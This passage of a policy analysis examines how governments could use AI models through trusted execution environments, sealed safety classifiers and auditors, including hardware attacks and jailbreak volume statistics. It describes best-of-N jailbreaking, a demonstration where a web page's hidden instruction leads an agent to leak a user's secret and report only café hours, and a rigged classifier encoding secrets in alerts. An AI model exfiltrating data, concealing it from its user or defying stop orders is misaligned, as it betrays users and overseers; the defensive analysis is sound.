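A government can keep its queries from a supplier by running the model itself, but the supplier then loses control of the weights. Confidential computing instead lets the supplier run the model on a machine it cannot see inside. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, and the government's computers check which software is running there before they send anything. On current chips, this slows the model only slightly. The main weakness for states is that the check relies on the chip makers, and the leading ones are American.

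### How a sealed query works

Suppose the health ministry's scientist sends her question about the virus to a supplier that offers this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describe broadly similar procedures:

1. The supplier starts its AI software inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the operating system never receives.
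2. As the software loads, the processor measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The TEE creates a pair of keys. It can give the public key to anyone, but the matching private key stays inside.
4. The scientist's computer sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The processor returns a signed report that ties together the fingerprint, the public key and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
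5. Her computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
6. Her computer and the TEE agree on a secret key for the conversation.
7. She sends the encrypted query. The supplier's network equipment passes it on without being able to read it, the TEE decrypts it, and the model computes an answer.
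8. The TEE encrypts the answer, which only her computer can open, and discards the text.

The manufacturer builds a different secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for that key. A valid signature therefore shows that a genuine chip produced the report, provided nobody else has the key.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, so the sealed area has to include them. The main processor checks the GPU's own attestation and encrypts the data that passes between them. NVIDIA's H100 GPU supports this, but it does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Meta accepts the risk for now, partly because nobody sells equipment for tapping those links. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links.

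If the design works as intended, the supplier has no readable text to give a court. A CLOUD Act order would produce only metadata and perhaps some encrypted files. An intelligence agency could order the supplier to make the software copy new queries, but that would change the software's fingerprint, and the ministry's computers would not connect.

### Protecting weights on the recipient's machine

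The same design can protect a supplier's weights in a ministry's own building. The supplier delivers encrypted weights, and a TEE on the ministry's machine sends an attestation to the supplier's key server. If the fingerprint in the attestation matches that of the approved program, the server releases the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can open. NVIDIA publishes such a reference design. The customer never receives readable weights, and the supplier sees no queries or usage records unless the customer allows it.

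This would give the supplier more control than an ordinary disconnected installation. The TEE would need the key again after a restart, so the supplier could then stop the model by withholding the key. The program could also shut itself down after, say, 30 days without renewed permission. But the supplier's government could use these same controls to cut the ministry off. The supplier would still lack evidence of misuse unless the sealed software checked for it.

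As with any disconnected installation, the ministry's engineers could try to steal the weights from the machine. A report by the research institute RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, advises running models with dangerous capabilities in TEEs that resist physical attack. Intel and AMD don't promise such resistance for their current TEEs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 20 experts contributed, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance. A tamper-proof module for weights, which engineers would still have to "design and build", ranks eighth.

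### Existing systems and what they cost

WhatsApp uses Meta's Private Processing for features such as summarising unread messages. Before a phone connects, it checks that the internet company Cloudflare has recorded the server software's fingerprint in a log, so Meta cannot secretly prepare a special version for one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, which makes it harder to steer a chosen user to a compromised machine. A ministry with its own reserved servers would lose this second protection, because an attacker would know which machines to target. The ministry might be safer sharing a large pool of servers with the supplier's other customers.

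*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced a confidential inference service on its Azure cloud in 2024 and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar systems. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a design, not a product that a ministry can buy. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027.

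Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that protecting a chat service on an H100 added negligible delay with larger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured how much protection reduced the amount of text an H100 could process in a given time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of the same B200 machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in the result, but they publish their settings in detail.

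| Setup | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4–8%, less with larger workloads | Chrapek and Copik |
| One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, adjusted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Encrypting data and instructions as they move between chips causes a delay, but the GPU itself calculates as fast as it does without the protection. In one test, sending an instruction to the GPU took 15.7 millionths of a second instead of 3.45. A simulated model that sent about 181 instructions for each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software bundled the instructions together, the protected version took only 4 per cent longer. Asad and Grunseid did not test models spread over several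 machines, where they expect efficient protection to be harder to provide.

### What attestation does not prove

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copied every query into the supplier's log would still have a valid fingerprint. An inspector whom both sides accept therefore has to read the code and confirm that the running program was made from it. For that confirmation, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file.

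The fingerprint can also miss things that affect how the software behaves. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of the WhatsApp system, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). On NVIDIA's B300 machines, customers can verify that the GPUs are in protected mode, but according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), they cannot yet verify the software that manages the network between the GPUs, or how it routes data.

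Meta lets eligible researchers examine its programs but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. An outsider can tell whether those instructions have changed, but not what they contain. In theory, the instructions could direct a model to slip details from a query into its web searches.

Web searches and other tool calls leave the TEE even without tampering. Shiina and colleagues point out that a TEE does not itself restrict what a program sends over the network. Their own system, CORDE, records each disclosure for the user to inspect. When Meta's model searches the web, it sends the search terms in plain text. Meta allows at most five searches per request, each of up to 100 characters. A search for "flu mutations that escape current vaccine antibodies" would fit, at 52 characters. A ministry could switch off web search, or keep a library of scientific articles inside the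 TEE, but the model would then lack the latest news.

Metadata also stays visible. The *Security Model* for an encrypted AI service from Cohere, a Canadian company, lists timing, message sizes and the choice of model among the things an observer may still see. Meta uses anonymous credentials to hide which user sent a request. A ministry could use the same technique to hide which official was asking, but the supplier would probably still know which government it was serving. The machine's operator can also stop the service at any time, so hiding the queries does not protect against a cutoff.

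### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. It can expose protected data and the keys that sign attestations. It also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the main processor's TEE. Someone with stolen keys could run a model outside a TEE while users' computers received attestations that it was running inside one.

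Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a flaw to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protections, the same position Intel took after two similar attacks on older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. AMD did release fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope too (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

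The companies' position makes sense for an ordinary business that rents a server and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. The data centre's guards and cameras protect against intruders. But a foreign ministry has to consider that the data centre's owner might carry out the attack on orders from the owner's government.

Some attacks need no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious cloud operator could recover users' questions to a language model from Intel's TEEs. They warned Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, among others, in November 2025. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent this in the software they run inside the TEE. An AMD flaw let a malicious operator read and change protected memory and forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware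 security protections*. Attestations normally list the version of the processor's internal software, so a ministry's computers can reject machines that lack a known fix, but this does not protect against undisclosed flaws.

The location of the machine matters even when its contents are encrypted. The queries are more at risk if the machine is in the supplier's data centre, and the model's weights are more at risk if it is in the ministry's building. A site that neither side could enter alone would reduce both risks, but someone would still have to guard it against the host country's government.

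### Chip makers under the supplier's government

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California. According to Gloria Z, anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. An American agency with that ability could have the supplier redirect a ministry's queries to an ordinary computer. The ministry would not notice, because the computer would present a false attestation that matched the published code.

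The agency would need one partner to redirect the queries and, unless it had stolen a key from a real chip, another to provide the signature. US authorities have jurisdiction over both the supplier and the chip maker. Cloudflare, which keeps the log of approved software, is also American. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. Meta's choices are understandable for a messaging service, but they don't address such collusion, which should worry a foreign ministry most.

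It is unclear whether US law could force a chip maker to sign a false attestation. Section 702 covers companies with access to communications or to the equipment that carries them, and a company that sold a processor years ago may have neither. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple contested it, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided the question. A chip maker would also risk losing customers worldwide if such help became known, but a company's reluctance is not enough to pass the recipient's test.

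Buying from a second chip maker helps only if that company is outside the first one's jurisdiction. Requiring signatures from both Intel and AMD would not help, because both are under US jurisdiction. Adding a Chinese processor that also handled readable queries could make matters worse, because spies could then get the queries by compromising either processor. It would be better for the second vendor to make the device that controls the machine's only connection to the outside. Sending queries out unnoticed would then be much harder, even if the American processor had a hidden weakness. The ministry would need to guard that device, which is easiest in its own building.

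A ministry could also choose an operator outside the United States. Even with a false attestation, an agency would then have to persuade or hack that operator to redirect the queries. A Swedish company could be the operator, but only if the supplier trusted it to house the encrypted weights.

Jointly held keys would make forgery harder without requiring new processors. Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust over several parties. The recipient's engineers could, for example, install their own security chip in each approved server, and ministry computers could require its signature as well as the manufacturer's. A false certificate from Intel would then not be enough. The ministry's computers could also accept software updates only if both sides had signed them. The extra signatures would not reveal a weakness built into the processor, though, and the engineers would need a way to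 tell if someone had moved their chip to another machine.

Inspecting chips would address hidden weaknesses more directly but is the hardest remedy to carry out. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security components, and some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks, but the designs of leading GPUs remain secret. Even with a published design, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the factory had followed it. Engineers can take apart a sample, but this destroys those chips and does not guarantee that the others are the same. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance.

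Of these measures, an independent operator and jointly held keys look the most useful for the next few years. With both in place, forging an attestation would usually require help or a break-in in each of two countries. Neither measure would offer much protection if the processor had a secret weakness.

A ministry should at least check attestations itself. Cohere is Canadian, but its encrypted service relies on Intel's verification service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, so its customers depend on an American company for that step. If the ministry ran the check itself, it would no longer depend on Intel's service, but its software would still have to trust Intel's certificates.

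### Cryptography without trusted chips

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust chip makers. The ministry encrypts its query with a key that only it holds, and the supplier calculates on the encrypted numbers. When the supplier adds or multiplies two of them, the result decrypts to the sum or product of the originals. The supplier can combine many such steps to produce an encrypted answer without learning the question.

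Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for ordinary government work. THOR, a homomorphic system that runs on a single GPU, took about 10 minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT, a 2018 model thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. At that rate, 500 tokens would take about 40 minutes. Language models also use functions more complex than addition and multiplication, and homomorphic systems have to approximate these with long series of additions and multiplications.

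Secure multi-party computation splits a secret among several computers. To hide the number 12, a ministry could give one server 40 and another −28. If it chooses the first number at random from a large enough range, neither server learns anything from its own share. Each server can add shares by itself, but the servers must exchange messages to multiply or compute more complex functions. PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce each token with a model of 7 billion weights.

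Multi-party computation also depends on the servers' shares staying separate. If American companies ran all the servers, one government could order every company to hand over its share. The ministry could avoid this by running one server itself, as long as the method stayed secure even if the companies running all the others cooperated. The ministry's server would then have to exchange messages constantly with the supplier over a slower, long-distance connection.

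Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, propose a faster compromise called Talaria. A TEE under the customer's control handles the readable text, while the supplier's ordinary GPUs do the calculations that need the weights. If E stands for the customer's data and W for the weights, the model needs the product EW. The TEE adds a random mask, M, and sends E + M to the GPU, which returns:

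(E + M)W = EW + MW

The TEE then subtracts MW to get the correct result. It doesn't have the weights, W, so the supplier first multiplies a set of random patterns by them and sends back the products. The TEE makes each new mask from a secret mixture of those patterns, so it can calculate MW by mixing the products in the same way.

In tests, attackers who could reconstruct more than 97.5 per cent of the tokens without the masks recovered an average of 1.34 per cent with them. The masks did not change the model's answers. But the supplier knows the random patterns, and there are fewer of them than the data has dimensions, so it might be able to cancel the mask for part of the data. A government would want independent cryptographers to examine this before relying on the system. Huang and colleagues assume that the supplier follows the procedure, and they exclude physical and supply-chain attacks.

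Talaria still needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) because it decrypts the query there. A ministry might be able to run that part on its own computers, but they would have to exchange data with the GPUs repeatedly for every token, so the GPUs would probably need to be close by.

Homomorphic encryption gives the strongest secrecy of these methods, but the supplier would be almost unable to detect misuse. The supplier could run a safety classifier on an encrypted query, but only the ministry could decrypt the result.

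## Can automated checks find forbidden uses while the content stays sealed?

If a supplier could run its safety classifiers where nobody can read the queries, and release only a short alert, it might catch forbidden uses while learning little else. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced similar services in 2026, mainly for banks and other businesses. They work best when the customer and the supplier want to stop the same person. Catching a government that breaks the rules itself is harder, because someone outside that government has to receive the alerts, and most alerts are likely to be false.

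### Why suppliers want to check queries together

A classifier that examines each query alone keeps no record of earlier ones. Attackers can exploit this with best-of-N jailbreaking, in which software sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance of passing the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Even if the classifier correctly blocks 297 of them, nothing in the system shows that all 300 came from the same user.

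In some misuse, no single query looks suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's example of requests that look like ordinary research separately but together suggest a cyberattack. AI agents can spread the work further. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI also wants to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing to act after a user tells them to stop.

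A system has to keep some record of earlier queries to find patterns like these, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could store the full text, or only a label or numerical summary of each query. A summary reveals less if someone obtains it, but gives an investigator less information. Under strict zero data retention, the supplier has no earlier text to examine.

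### From the supplier's log to the customer's

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all queries to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention with older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes the accompanying safeguards. Employees could read a conversation only if a classifier had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they accessed data. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it needed them for a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

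Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood the safety case for keeping data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on those terms. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so the company wants its own cleared staff to do any reviewing. A defence ministry has the same difficulty with classified files, and its officials may face prison for showing them to an unauthorised person.

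OpenAI responded with a competing design, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. Automated systems look for misuse across related queries, which are either stored by the customer or stored by OpenAI, encrypted under keys the customer controls. When the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but does not receive the text. The customer gets the full alert and may share the underlying material to appeal. OpenAI published a white paper on 22 September, and in its documentation for software customers it now requires customer-controlled storage for anyone who combines the system with zero data retention.

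Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes as pushback from businesses. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including some in the public sector. *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security) reports that eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access and when a person could look at the data.

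Customers who use the new system still have to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor, as The Stack notes, but they can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. The software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen login details or of serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, but the team can look up the relevant queries in its own log.

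The system reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now store their prompts and responses themselves. Two days later, Pogorelec described the beta as covering Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, but not yet Microsoft's.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
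|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the queries | Anthropic, or the cloud platform the customer uses | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this option |
| Where alerts go | Anthropic | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Customer |
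| Who reviews flagged content | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer | Customer, if it chooses fully automated monitoring |
| Main exceptions | Longer storage for safety investigations or legal duties | Human review of images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Each protection applies only if the customer selects it |

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can hold both the case and the alert.

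### When the customer is a government

Suppose a thief steals the password of the health ministry scientist who asked about the virus, and uses her account to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. With Anthropic's new system, the alert goes to the ministry's security team, which can check whether the scientist was at work that day, read the queries and close the account. The thief threatens the ministry as well as Anthropic, so the ministry has a strong reason to act, and no foreigner needs to see the scientist's research.

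If the government has ordered the laboratory to develop a weapon, the alert goes to the government that is breaking the rules, as it does with a disconnected installation. Its security staff could even pass the alert to the laboratory so that the scientists learn which questions to rephrase. A bank that ignored such alerts might have to explain itself to a regulator or prosecutor, but a government may have nobody above it who could intervene. The design therefore fails the supplier's test in the case that matters most between states, because the people who notice the forbidden use would not stop it.

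Anthropic may still detect some of this misuse by other means. It continues to run real-time classifiers on all traffic under the temporary zero-retention arrangement offered until customers can switch to the new system. Under its zero-retention agreements, it also keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its rules. If it does the same under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it would probably notice an official who openly asked for help with a nerve agent, but would be much less likely to notice one who asked fifty careful questions about antibodies.

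OpenAI's design gives the supplier more information to act on. If one ministry produced 20 severe biological alerts in a week, OpenAI could ask for an explanation or suspend the account. It would know that the ministry was doing something sensitive in biology, but not whether the scientists were predicting a natural mutation or engineering one, since both could fall into the same category. An American agency could learn the same thing by ordering the company to hand over its alerts. A label reveals far less than a query, but it still comes from the content, and a government that reads the recipient's test strictly would object to it.

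Both companies promise that their employees cannot see the queries, which is less than the recipient's test requires. The supplier's software has to read the text to check it. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions running that software in a trusted execution environment. Without one, the customer's key protects only the stored log, and the supplier's government could order the company to copy what the software reads.

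Customer-held logs also create an archive that would not exist under strict zero data retention. Under the CLOUD Act, US investigators might argue that a supplier with standing permission to read the log controls it. No court appears to have decided this. A ministry that keeps the log with Amazon or Google gives investigators a second American company to approach. Amazon runs the monitoring for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

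A sealed classifier would remove much of this risk. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than company policy alone. In the strictest version, the model and the classifier would both run inside a TEE, and only the answer and a fixed-size alert would come out. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties, and all three become harder when the customer is a state.

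### A hypothetical day of alerts

In a hypothetical example, a government sends 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 10 are forbidden. The sealed classifier detects 90 per cent of forbidden queries and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of lawful ones, which would make it a good classifier.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- All alerts: about 1,009, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are real

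The supplier cannot tell the 9 real alerts from the 1,000 false alarms by their categories and severities. It also cannot detect violations from the daily total, because a government that broke no rules would still produce about 1,000 alerts a day. If the false alarms occurred independently, that number would typically vary by about 32 in either direction, more than the 9 real alerts add.

Human reviewers would separate the forbidden uses from the false alarms. At five minutes per alert, they would need 84 hours for each day's alerts, so one customer would occupy ten or eleven people full time. If the reviewers worked for the supplier, they would read about 365,000 lawful government queries a year. The classifier would have flagged those queries because they touched on weapons, hacking or surveillance, so they would include many that the government most wanted to hide.

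Appeals would leak information too. OpenAI lets customers clear up a false alarm by sharing relevant material, which is reasonable for a business with one or two disputes a year. A government with 1,000 false alarms a day would have to either show a foreign company many secrets or leave suspicions unanswered. If it left them unanswered, the supplier could not tell a country with a legitimate secret, such as a gap in its soldiers' protection against a disease, from one with a secret weapons programme.

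A better classifier would help, but for half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about nine in every million lawful queries, less than a hundredth as many as in the example.

Checking each person's queries together can help more than improving the classifier. Suppose 10,000 officials each send 100 of the million queries, and the system alerts the supplier only if the same person sets off the classifier three times in a day. An official who sends no forbidden queries would set off the classifier about once every ten days, so the rule would wrongly flag only one or two people a day. If all ten forbidden queries came from one person, the rule would almost certainly catch that person. The supplier would then receive two or three alerts, one of them real, instead of 1,009.

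That result assumes that false alarms fall on officials at random. In practice, they would fall mostly on people whose lawful work resembles a forbidden project, so the vaccine scientist might set off at least three every day. An offender could also avoid the rule by dividing the ten queries among ten colleagues. The system could count alerts for each laboratory instead of each person, but innocent laboratories would then reach the threshold more often.

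### CORDE and the record of what leaves

A government that accepts some alerts will want to know exactly what they contain. CORDE, a system that Shiina and colleagues built at the company Acompany, provides a record of this. It treats anything derived from a user's text as private, including web searches, summaries and safety labels. Before any of this data leaves the TEE, CORDE sends the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log in a separate TEE. It releases the data only after the log confirms that it has stored the entry, so nothing leaves if the log fails.

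The log numbers each user's entries in order and signs a statement of the latest number, so the user can later check that the log is complete. If that number is 1,009, the ministry's computer checks that it has received every entry from 1 to 1,009 and that nobody has altered them. A supplier might keep two logs and show the ministry the one with fewer entries. To prevent this, CORDE ties the AI service to one log with its own cryptographic key, and the ministry's computer checks for that key before it sends a query and again when it reads the entries.

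CORDE can help investigate a harmful disclosure but does not prevent it. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction on the café's web page led the agent to send the secret to an outside address and then report only the opening hours. The log held the full outgoing request, so the user could discover the leak. The user then sent the provider a summary without the secret. An AI investigator inside the TEE read the saved conversation, traced the leak to the web page and wrote a report that omitted the secret.

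The same method might help with appeals. Inside the TEE, an AI investigator could read the queries around a flagged one and tell the supplier only whether they looked like vaccine research. However, it would make mistakes of its own, and a government working on a forbidden project could deceive it with a convincing cover story.

The logging adds little time. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44 per cent. All 13,402 requests that the agents sent to outside tools matched an entry in the log. The agents completed only 13 per cent of the tasks with or without the log, which reflects the model they used more than the logging. In a separate test, the log could store almost 880 entries a second, so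 it could easily handle 1,009 alerts a day.

As with any TEE, CORDE's users have to trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the code. Its guarantees do not cover what recipients do with data afterwards, or what an observer can infer from timing. It also does not handle results that combine several users' data, so a system that looks for misuse across accounts would have to treat the whole ministry as one user.

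Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider will avoid any abuse that users could detect, for fear of losing their trust. This is reasonable for a company that sells privacy to businesses, but an intelligence agency might not mind if the trade ministry found out in March that someone had read its fallback position in January, while negotiations were still under way.

A complete log also helps a government that breaks the rules, because it shows which queries caused an alert and which did not. The supplier could ask for the log to open only after some months, which would make it harder for such a government to adjust its queries. But the delay would also mean that an honest government learns of an improper disclosure later.

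### Usage totals and encrypted checks

Another approach gives the supplier statistics instead of individual alerts. Shiina and colleagues mention Clio, which Anthropic developed, and Urania, which adds a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Both describe broad patterns in how people use AI while limiting what anyone can learn about a single conversation.

Differential privacy adds random variation to a published result so that no one conversation affects it much. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number that the designers choose. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11 for one conversation and about 2.7 for ten. The protection covers forbidden conversations as well as innocent ones, so a supplier that saw the result would have only weak evidence of whether a small weapons project had held ten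 conversations with the model.

Totals could still reveal mass surveillance, as billing data can, but they protect individuals' confidentiality better than a state's. If the share of a defence ministry's queries about hypersonic missiles doubled within months, a foreign intelligence service would very much want to know, even if it didn't care which official had asked.

Encryption could hide the queries from the safety service. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes such a method for AI agents. A trusted environment turns the agent's task and its intended action into numbers and encrypts them. An outside safety service then compares the encrypted numbers without learning what they represent, and the software that controls the agent makes the final decision. This suits a ministry that wants expert help controlling its own agents, but it does not help a supplier police the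 ministry, because the ministry can run the controlling software and ignore the result.

### Who writes the classifier?

The supplier would normally write the classifier, since it knows its model's weaknesses and sees attacks on other customers. It would also need to update the classifier often, because people regularly find new ways round safeguards and a version that is months old may miss them. But the ministry's computers will reject each update until the ministry has approved it. A careful review might take weeks, while the supplier may want to close a dangerous gap the same day.

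Suppliers have good reason to keep a classifier secret. With a copy, a weapons laboratory could test thousands of wordings on its own computers and send only those that passed. The failed attempts would never reach the model, so there would be nothing unusual to detect.

A secret classifier could let a foreign state search the recipient state's queries. It might return "cyber, low severity" whenever an official mentioned a particular dissident, and the alert would look like any other false alarm. Limiting the size of alerts does not solve this. Eight categories and four severity levels give 32 possible alerts, so two in a row have 1,024 possible combinations. That is enough to encode any whole-number tariff from 0 to 100 per cent, so a rigged classifier could reveal a trade ministry's fallback position in two alerts. Shiina and colleagues note that leakage through repeated reviews remains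 an open issue for OpenAI's system. CORDE would record such alerts but would not show that they contained a code.

Governments already worry about software of this kind. Antivirus programs scan a customer's files against lists that the maker keeps updating, and some send suspicious files back to the maker. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus products made by the Russian company Kaspersky, because it feared that the Russian government could exploit the products' access. A foreign ministry could reasonably fear that the US government would exploit a secret American classifier in the same way.

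A state could test a classifier without seeing how it works. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a similar test of a whole model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in a sealed environment on Google's cloud, and the testing organisation AVERI sent it encrypted prompts that no model had processed before. Google kept the weights private, and AVERI decrypted and judged the answers itself. A ministry could likewise send a sealed classifier thousands of harmless queries on subjects the ministry considers sensitive and see which ones set off an alert. This would reveal a classifier that flagged too many queries about trade policy, but probably not one that reacted to a single name the testers had not thought to try.

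The supplier and the ministry could also agree on a public list of forbidden uses and possible alerts, and let the supplier keep only the detection method secret. Both would sign each update, and an outside inspector could read the code on the ministry's behalf. Urgent updates could take effect immediately if their alerts went only to the ministry until the inspector approved them. The supplier would be less able to act in the meantime, but it could not use an emergency as an excuse to search the ministry's queries.

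Whether a state accepts a secret classifier will probably depend on who receives the alerts. If only its own security staff receive them, the risk is small as long as the software is sealed, and a health or tax ministry might welcome the help. If the supplier also receives them, a government on good terms with the supplier's state might accept this for civilian work, with a log of every alert. Its defence ministry and intelligence service would have much stronger reasons to refuse, and could use an open-weight model for much of their work instead.

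## Could an independent auditor satisfy both sides?

An auditor could confirm that the agreed software is running without reading any queries. Deciding whether a flagged query breaks the rules is harder, because somebody has to read it. The recipient's test rules out a foreign reader, so the auditor would have to be a citizen of the recipient state whom the supplier also trusts. Governments have handled similar problems in two older arrangements, one for American searches of European bank data and one for nuclear inspections.

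### Three jobs for an auditor

An auditor might check that the running code matches what the two sides agreed. The auditor would need the source code of the server software and the safety classifier, a way to build the program from that code, and attestations from the machines. None of this contains queries, but the auditor would learn how the classifier works, so the check puts the supplier's secrets at more risk than the ministry's.

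Reviewing flagged queries exposes the ministry's confidential work. If the health ministry scientist's question about the virus sets off an alert, the reviewer has to read the question, the attached laboratory results and probably some queries sent around the same time. The reviewer also needs to know enough virology to distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

The third job is to investigate an accusation, for example after a defector tells a newspaper that the laboratory is building a weapon. The auditor would need to read all of the laboratory's queries from the period and question its staff. The auditor might also need to visit the laboratory, since queries show what scientists asked but not what they made. Such investigations would be rare, but they would reveal more than the other two jobs. They also depend on records that zero data retention would have removed from the supplier's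 machines.

### A record that reveals nothing until it is needed

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a record that could help with the first and third jobs. In the paper's example, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications and keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the declared model and rules on the file she submitted.

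The agency first computes a hash, or fingerprint, of her file. It then strips out hidden text, which might contain instructions such as "assign maximum score", and hashes the cleaned version. The model runs inside a TEE, which measures the model, the scoring rules and the standing instructions. The TEE also hashes the full input and the output, adds a timestamp from an outside authority and signs the whole record.

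An auditor compares the TEE's measurement with a list of approved fingerprints, and the file's hash with the original application's. If someone had swapped the model, altered the application or changed the score afterwards, one of the fingerprints would not match. The auditor does not need to see the model or the scoring rules.

Bicakci stresses that the record does not prove the score was fair. The record also depends on who keeps the list of approved fingerprints. He prefers an independent body, such as a regulator, because an agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest.

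The TEE could send the auditor a numbered, signed hash of each query a ministry made, while the ministry kept the text. If someone later accused the ministry, it would have to produce text that matched the hashes, so it could not replace a question about weapons with one about vaccines. The TEE would need to mix a secret random number into each hash. Otherwise a spy could hash "our final offer is a 7 per cent tariff" with every possible percentage and see which one matched.

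The ministry could still refuse to produce the text, which would leave the accusation unresolved.

### The SWIFT agreement

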